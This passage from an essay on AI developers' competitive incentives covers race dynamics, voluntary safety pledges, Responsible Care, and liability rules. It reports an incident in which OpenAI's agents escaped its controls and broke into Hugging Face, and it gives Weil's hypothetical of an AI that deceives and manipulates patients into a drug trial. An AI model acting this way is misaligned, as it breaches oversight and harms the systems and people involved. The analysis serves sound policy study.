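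Competition can also weaken a manager's scruples without driving the company out of business. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) assumes that business owners will give up more profit to act ethically when they are richer. If one shoe manufacturer hires children and cuts its prices, its rivals earn less and become less willing to pay for an adult workforce. Shleifer applies similar reasoning to corruption, executive pay, manipulated earnings and commercial activities at universities. He thinks competition helps explain why the conduct spreads in all these cases, which people tend to blame on greed.

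Appeals should therefore work best on companies with profits to spare. Protesters can influence Nike, which earns extra from its name, more easily than a subcontractor who is barely surviving. The leading AI developers can raise enormous sums, which should make them more like Nike, but their rivals are close and money can't make up for a month's delay. Shleifer also doubts that regulation can do much where enforcement is weak, though he expects competition to improve ethics in the long run by making societies richer.

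Other economists dispute that fiercer competition makes companies behave worse. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argue in *The Morality of Markets* that two effects of competition on ethics cancel out. A company that behaves well loses more customers when competition is intense, but it earns less from each customer, so losing one reduces its profit by less.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that customers will pay $2 less for a product made ethically, and its maker would give up $3 per sale to behave well. The maker can cut its price by $2, keep its customers and still feel $1 better off per sale than if it behaved less ethically, however intense the competition is. But a company that already makes less than $2 profit per sale would lose money by cutting its price, so it has to copy its less ethical rivals. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore want to shield very ethical suppliers and non-profits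 from intense competition, but warn against weakening competition generally.

Their basic result fits frontier AI poorly. It assumes that the cost of behaving well rises in proportion to sales, but a month of testing delays a model just as long whether it has a thousand users or a billion. It also assumes that a company can offset the disadvantage of behaving well by lowering its price, but a discount may not win back customers who are already tied to the company that released first.

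### "Better us than them"

Conscience can also become a reason to race. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models there and, before that, at OpenAI. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, similarly said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

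Dewatripont and Tirole use the term "replacement logic" for the argument that if one party doesn't do something, another will, and they list arms dealers and doctors who overprescribe opioids among the people who use it. The argument can still be right. Suppose a reckless developer working alone has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful one has a 20% chance. If the careful developer joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 25%. But if competition makes both developers hurry, adding 6 percentage points to each figure, joining raises the risk to 31%. So a developer that uses this argument has to show that it is safer than its rivals and that its presence doesn't speed them up much.

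Only one developer can be the most careful, but each judges its own carefulness. Warnings about the danger don't resolve this, because the more a manager fears a reckless rival, the more important it seems to beat that rival.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful developer can also make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques for others to adopt, and risk analyses that help the public judge the industry. It also uses its reputation to recruit. Amodei writes that many recruits came because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

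If this works, the consciences of engineers and customers change what the company stands to gain, which exhortation alone does not do. In the worked game, suppose that staff and customers worth t move from a hasty developer to a careful one. The careful developer then earns 1 + t and the hasty one 8 − t. The thresholds for t are 2 and 3, the same as for the penalty F, so a mild preference for responsible employers would not be enough.

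Amodei has seen a lot of recruitment, but he is not neutral, and he doesn't say which practices spread this way. Rivals may also take an interest in a practice without adopting it. One practice may be spreading now. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps across the industry. Because the government was partly responsible, this is weak evidence that recruits and customers can spread a practice by themselves.

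Companies also gain reputation only from practices that people can see. OpenAI used weaker safeguards on the internal tests behind the Hugging Face break-in. This is roughly what one would expect from a company protecting its reputation, since few recruits or customers would have known about the tests.

Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits to a tension in his own strategy, since a leading company has more influence over other companies, but being ahead speeds up the whole field.

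Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responds to an earlier version of Amodei's case. Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but argues that Amodei's commercial ambitions outweigh his worry about AI, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He argues that commercial pressure weakens good intentions in predictable ways, and that outside monitoring fails without government force behind it. His example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

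A proposal that benefits Anthropic doesn't refute Amodei's argument, because a race to the top is supposed to make good practice profitable. The harder cases are those where conscience and profit conflict. In February 2026, Anthropic followed conscience when it refused the US government's terms, but not when it withdrew its promise to pause training. This suggests that conscience has some influence on Anthropic, but less when acting on it would mean falling behind in capability.

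Anthropic's success also counts against the simplest account of selection, in which competition drives out cautious companies. Karpf says Anthropic is winning the AI race and has had two profitable quarters in a row, so a reputation for caution has not ruined it. But it may have done well because its caution has not slowed it down much.

### Resignations and open letters

In March 2023 thousands of researchers and technology leaders asked developers to stop training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Nothing enforced the request. Juvshik's *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* points out that any company that carried on could get ahead and still benefit from the safer industry created by the others' pause. OpenAI kept rolling out GPT-4, and the rest of the industry kept training.

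In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, rather than asking any company to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone. The signatories were in the position of Schelling's hockey player, who would not wear a helmet alone but would have welcomed a league rule requiring one.

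Coxon's resignation came six weeks later and reached far more people than earlier ones. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), his post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Current Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

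Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument than his predecessors. He thinks the timing was better, because many Americans had turned against data centres that year. He also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

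Amodei's call for a slower pace, which the other three leaders endorsed, came within a week of the resignation. It is tempting to give Coxon the credit, but several things had happened before he posted:

- The July letter had already shown that Amodei and Pachocki wanted the means to slow down.
- Pachocki had published an essay the day before Coxon's post, in which he favoured voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules.
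- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI on 3 September, as Hajdari (2026), in *'A gamble with our lives'*, reports.

Coxon probably affected the timing of the September statements and how much attention they got, but it is much less clear that he caused them. He had not removed the pressure to race. That week, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. Cheng (2026) likewise noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

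The headline of *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about the threat. This is a little unfair, because according to Hajdari, he suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might eventually be necessary and urged researchers at the leading companies to "call for different conditions".

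Appeals like these can matter a great deal when incentives are already close to sufficient. In the worked game with a penalty of 2.5, a joint letter changes both developers' choices if it leads each to put the chance that its rival is careful at 60% instead of 40%, but the same letter changes neither choice when there is no penalty.

### When a penalty weakens conscience

An experiment in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) suggests that even if appeals need a penalty behind them, some penalties are no better than none. The experiment covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Some parents collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind with them. After four weeks, six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine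 at the start of week 17.

Averaging the results for each centre gives these numbers of late collections per week:

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine led them to see the extra time as something they were paying for. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The contract had not specified what would happen to late parents, who may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Once the fine was introduced, they could infer that the penalty would probably be no worse than 10 shekels.

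They accept that a very large fine might have stopped lateness altogether. The result may also not generalise. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in online surveys and found that respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine. But people's predictions about an imaginary day-care centre are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents.

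In the worked game, the same thing could happen to a developer. Suppose its managers feel a moral loss of 2.5 from haste, so they are careful when they trust their rival. A regulator then introduces a fine with an expected cost of 1. If the managers start to see the fine as the price of haste, and their moral loss falls to 0.5, the total is only 1.5. This is below 2, so they become hasty even if they trust their rival completely. A fine with an expected cost of 4 would have kept them careful even if they felt no moral loss.

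Economists say that an incentive crowds out moral motives when it weakens them. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed fifty experiments and found that incentives weakened moral motives more often than they strengthened them. They describe four ways a penalty can do this. It can suggest that whoever imposed it is selfish or distrustful, make a moral decision look like a commercial one, make people feel controlled, or change what they learn to value over time. When Boston's fire department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days, ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before.

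The damage can continue after the incentive is removed. In one of the experiments, students who had played under a scheme of rewards and penalties contributed 26% less to a common fund after the scheme ended than students who had never experienced it. A regulator that tries a small fine and then drops it may therefore not get the old behaviour back.

These experiments mostly involve students, parents and villagers, so they are only a rough guide to companies. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that incentives do the least harm where people had few moral motives to begin with. A fine can't weaken the moral motives of a developer that cares only about profit. The danger is greater at a company where engineers can currently stop a release by arguing that it would be wrong, because managers could then reply that the fine costs less than the delay.

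### When penalties and norms reinforce each other

In some of the experiments, incentives strengthened people's moral motives. Swiss students playing for money hardly changed what they gave to a common fund when the experimenters imposed a mild penalty for giving too little, but they complied much better when they had voted for the penalty themselves. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest this was because only a penalty chosen by vote showed that the other students disapproved of giving too little.

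A penalty can also reassure people who want to cooperate that others won't exploit them. Students at Hokkaido University cooperated more when they learned that others would be punished for not cooperating, even though they faced no penalty themselves. In Colombia, villagers sharing a natural resource at first cooperated at high levels whether or not they had accepted a fine for taking too much. Cooperation slowly declined where they had rejected the fine but lasted where even a small one was in force, perhaps because the villagers no longer needed to punish overuse by taking more themselves.

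The benefit of penalties depends on people already sharing a norm against the conduct being penalized. In a game played by 16 groups of students around the world, some players penalized those who had contributed most. They did this more in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law, and it made penalties less beneficial there.

AI developers seem to share at least some of the necessary norm, since their leaders have publicly endorsed going more slowly. A rule they had helped choose, and that visibly bound their rivals, would resemble the penalty the Swiss students voted for, while a modest fine that a company could treat as a cost of doing business would be closer to the Haifa fine.

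## What voluntary promises have delivered

A voluntary pledge is a public promise with no outside penalty for breaking it. In the worked game, a pledge changes a developer's choice only if breaking it would lose the developer something, such as the trust of customers or staff. Suppose a developer loses 5 when outsiders find out it has broken its pledge. If they find out one time in four, the expected loss is 1.25, and the developer still does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. If they find out half the time, the expected loss is 2.5, and the developer will keep its word as long as it thinks its rival probably will too. So a pledge is worth much more when outsiders can tell whether a company has kept it.

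### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry offers a better test of voluntary promises than AI does, because American factories have to report their toxic emissions every year. In 1984 an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt the reputations of careful ones. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that all its members had to adopt.

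The code covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each year its chief executive signed a self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled nobody in its first decade.

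Some scholars expected the programme to work anyway, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers and would learn good practice from them. Others expected companies to join for the reputation and skimp on the effort. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested both predictions using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

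Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to others in the same business. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. It is therefore safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than to conclude that it held them back. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier than they were relative to non-members.

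Over the whole period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%. A member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction, and only the comparison with non-members shows that the code probably had little to do with it. The industry cut emissions faster after 1990, but because of companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and the public may have turned their attention to non-members. If so, joining eased some of the pressure on a company to cut its emissions.

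Two later studies used longer records and methods designed to separate the effect of joining from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year at the time, so the increase undid nearly four years of progress. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

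The programme seems to have made plants safer but more polluting over the same period. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies followed the code's advice where it saved them money, but had little reason to follow it where other people bore the harm.

### Would outside checks have been enough?

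King and Lenox thought that effective self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They pointed to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. By then the institute had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did its own inspections and ordered one shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation protected them from much of the competition. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator yet has comparable powers over them.

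The chemical association replaced its old codes with a new management system, as the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported, and from 2005 every member needed third-party certification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that compulsory certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant average effect on accidents.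 These results don't prove that certification did nothing, but they are evidence against the idea that an audit alone can make a weak promise effective. An auditor can confirm that a company has a working management system even if that system doesn't require the company to pollute less.

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, among other improvements. The report doesn't compare members with non-members, so the figure has the same weakness as the 50% fall in the 1990s.

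### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept the commitments.

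Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered these from what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

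On average, the companies met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

The individual questions are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which is also how they sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Eleven companies showed no evidence of doing any of the three things they had promised to do to protect model weights, and the average score for that commitment was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores they report for individual companies.)

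A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some signers barely train their own models and have few weights to protect. A high score doesn't prove good conduct either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

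It is even harder to tell whether the pledge changed anything. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. In Responsible Care, by contrast, the dirtier companies were more likely to join. But King and Lenox could compare its members with non-members, before and after the code began, on a government-defined measure. Nobody has comparable figures for the safety of AI developers.

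### Bletchley and Seoul

Later pledges were more specific, so it was easier to notice when companies broke them. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet let Britain's AI Safety Institute do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

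The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most demanding joint pledge so far. Sixteen companies initially signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK government, and four more joined later. Each company promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not reduce the risk enough.

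Anyone can check whether a company has published a document it promised. Yet by late 2025, eight of the twenty signers had not published theirs, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signers: MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai.

The twelve frameworks that companies did publish were mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The Seoul pledge depends on companies setting clear limits, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way of measuring them. Most also used phrases like "as appropriate" that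 let them decide later on important steps such as pausing development.

These are demanding standards for a young industry, and the evaluators had an interest in them because they all worked at SaferAI, a non-profit whose proposed framework supplied the criteria. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors. A lack of known methods therefore explains only part of the low scores.

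Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote down. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks. By May 2025 two companies, Anthropic and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews. Such reviews are less useful when a framework is vague, because a reviewer can hardly find that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

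### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new pledge at the White House. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

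1. Controls on the models themselves, to monitor their capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

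The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Some of what the companies promised required little extra effort, because they were already doing it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the leading developers already had controls of the first kind, and that these don't always work. OpenAI's controls had failed to keep its models off the internet before the Hugging Face break-in.

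Companies have to do more to meet the second and fourth layers. A year earlier, seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. These layers might have helped at OpenAI. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-ins. Under the accord, an independent board committee should hear about such warnings and make sure someone deals with them.

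But the accord sets no standard for the controls. A company with weak controls that work as intended could pass all four layers, much as a chemical company could follow Responsible Care without polluting less. The signers agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, so this may improve. The SI Force has since set its December deadline for hiring outside auditors.

### Promises a company makes alone

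A company can also make promises without waiting for its rivals or a government. The strongest Seoul commitment was not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot control. Anthropic had already made a similar promise, to pause development in such a case, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, citing less careful rivals.

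In terms of the worked game, Anthropic promised to be careful whatever its rival did, then decided it would not accept a payoff of 1 while a rival earned 8. That may have been the right decision, but competitive pressure was the main thing the promise had to withstand, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors.

OpenAI instead wrote the exception into its policy beforehand. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and to make no change that meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm.

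A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival does can help or harm. If the developer can respond quickly, a rival that cuts corners ends up with 4 instead of 8. That is less than the 6 each earns when both are careful, so the rival has a reason to be careful too. This works only if each can see what the other is doing. If both have such clauses and each wrongly believes the other has cut corners, both will relax their safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

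Companies write their own safety frameworks, so the management or board that approved one can easily abandon or replace it, and several companies have already weakened theirs. Stelling and colleagues found that some did so without a clear justification, and that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders find it hard to tell a sensible update from a weakening. The White House pledges are even easier to abandon, because a company can stop doing what it promised without revising anything, and it may be a long time before anyone notices.

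A company can make its promises harder to abandon by changing who controls it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. The directors cannot remove this power on their own, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

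The trust also controls who makes decisions, not what they decide, and it was already in place when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Directors who care only about safety might reach the same conclusion as Anthropic's management if they believe that falling behind would hand the lead to someone worse. A structure like this offers some protection against investors who want faster profits, but very little against this reasoning.

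### Do pledges turn into laws?

Defenders of voluntary pledges can reply that the first version of a promise matters less than what it leads to, and safety frameworks are their best example. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first ones before the Seoul summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes the Seoul commitments as drawing inspiration from them. Other companies wrote their own after the summit. The European Union then built frameworks into the Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. Within a few years of the first frameworks, California's SB 53 required large frontier developers to publish one.

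This is real progress, and it would probably have been slower if legislators had had to invent the practice themselves. Once one company has published a framework, it is also hard for its rivals to argue that nobody could reasonably write one.

Pledges can also outlast government rules. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but the 2023 voluntary commitments stayed in place because they had no legal force to revoke. They were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. It is hard to say how much their survival matters, because little is known about whether companies are keeping them.

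The objection to pledges is that they can also delay laws, because politicians can cite them as a reason not to legislate. When Trump announced the September accord, he also argued that companies should police themselves. But the accord acknowledges that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and Congress is considering bills on frontier AI. The debate therefore continues, though nobody can know whether Congress would have moved faster without the accord. King thinks self-regulation in other industries works best when members face the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaigners. If he is right, companies lose their main reason to keep a pledge once it removes the threat of regulation.

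Laws that copy pledges can also copy their weaknesses. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is harder to show that a developer broke a promise to take appropriate measures than a promise to run a specific test by a specific date, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. The fine is also small for the largest developers. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion, 30,000 times the maximum fine for a violation.

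## Liability and insurance

California can fine a developer at most $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, however much harm results. Damages normally have no such ceiling, because courts order liable companies to compensate victims for the harm. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company more reason to be careful when it could do more harm.

Suppose a developer estimates a 4% chance that a new model will do $50 million of damage to other companies' computers. If the developer would have to pay for all of the damage, its expected liability is $2 million. An extra month of testing that halves the risk reduces that by $1 million, so the testing is financially worthwhile if it costs less than $1 million. If the victims would win only half of their lawsuits, the testing would save the developer only $500,000, and it would no longer be worthwhile at a cost of $700,000.

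### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence standard requires a company to pay for harm its activity causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability requires it to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose and sank. Under the Hand rule, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a precaution only reduces the probability, the calculation uses the reduction. For example, a $1 million monitoring system that cuts the chance of a $50 million break-in from 5% to 1% prevents $2 million of expected harm, so a developer that does without it is negligent. A second $1 million system that would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% prevents only $250,000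 of expected harm, so the developer can skip it and owes nothing if the break-in then happens.

A developer under strict liability would make the same two decisions, since it would save money by buying the first system and lose money by buying the second. But it would also have to pay for the remaining $500,000 of expected harm. If the project earns only $300,000 more than a safer alternative, strict liability gives the developer a reason to choose the alternative. Under negligence, it would go ahead with the project, and other people would bear that risk.

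A negligence claim also succeeds only if a court can identify a precaution the developer failed to take. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that after a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk it imposed on other people. He expects them to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer ran the usual tests but not whether it should have trained the model at all. A developer that took all the customary precautions would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

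Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to assess the developer's precautions. The developer knows more about its models than any judge does, and strict liability gives it a financial reason to use that knowledge. Weil therefore wants courts to treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability because they are dangerous even when people are careful. Porcaro (2026) makes the same case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, arguing that nobody can fully remove the risk advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure.

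Neither standard helps if nobody traces the harm to the developer. OpenAI took days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a victim without access to OpenAI's records might never have found out whose agents they were.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that strict liability gained a lot of support that autumn, but warns that it could hold back open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. For example, a developer that is liable for what a law firm does with its model may prefer to sell legal services itself, so that it can control how the model is used.

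### When a company cannot pay

Suppose the courts in the worked game apply a negligence standard and hold a hasty developer liable one time in four. The expected penalty F is then a quarter of the damages the developer can pay. Caution is the better choice whatever the rival does if F exceeds 3, so damages must exceed 12 and the developer must own more than 12 to pay them.

| Damages | Developer's assets | Expected penalty | What the developers do |
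|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 1.5 | Both are hasty |
| 10 | 20 | 2.5 | Each does what it expects of its rival |
| 16 | 20 | 4 | Both are careful |
| 16 | 6 | 1.5 | Both are hasty |

In the last row the court awards 16 but can collect only 6, and it would still collect only 6 if it awarded 1,600. A company that cannot pay for all the damage it causes is judgment-proof, and it has no financial reason to worry about the part it cannot pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out the consequences. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on making it safe.

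Shavell also showed that the problem is milder under negligence. Suppose a company with $30 million could spend $2 million to cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company 5% of $30 million, or $1.5 million, so it doesn't take it. Under negligence, the precaution frees the company from liability altogether, saving it 10% of $30 million, or $3 million, so it does. This complicates the case for strict liability for AI, which supporters favor because courts can't see most of what a developer does. When a harm is too large for a company to pay for, strict liability gives it less reason than negligence does to take the precautions that courts can see.

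The leading developers are much richer than Shavell's electricity company and could pay for most ordinary accidents, but not for a catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system kills a million people, and at $10 million per life the damages would be $10 trillion. A small developer might be unable to pay for a harm of a few hundred million dollars, and if it is trying to catch up, it may already have the most to gain from rushing.

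Companies can also become judgment-proof on purpose. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that the wish to avoid liability for long-term hazards had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, as dangerous work moved to firms with few assets to lose.

Slow courts also weaken the threat of damages. A developer gains from haste immediately but may not pay damages for years. In the third row of the table, damages of 16 are enough to make both developers careful. If those damages are due in five years, and the developer values money 20% less for each year it has to wait (as a fast-growing company might), 16 is worth about 5.2 today. The expected penalty falls from 4 to 1.3, and both developers are hasty again.

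### Weil's proposal: damages for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages to address the judgment-proof problem. No court could collect damages after human extinction, or after a disaster that stopped the courts from working, but a smaller accident may reveal that a developer had been running such a risk. In that case, he argues, courts should make the developer pay for the risk on top of compensating the victims.

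His example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a dangerous drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. The system's misalignment hurt only a few people, but the developer could not have known when releasing it that the harm would be so limited.

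Weil gives a formula for a victim's punitive damages, S, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, judged by what the developer should have known when it trained or released the system. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total harm the system was expected to cause that courts can compensate. EP measures how closely the victim's type of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

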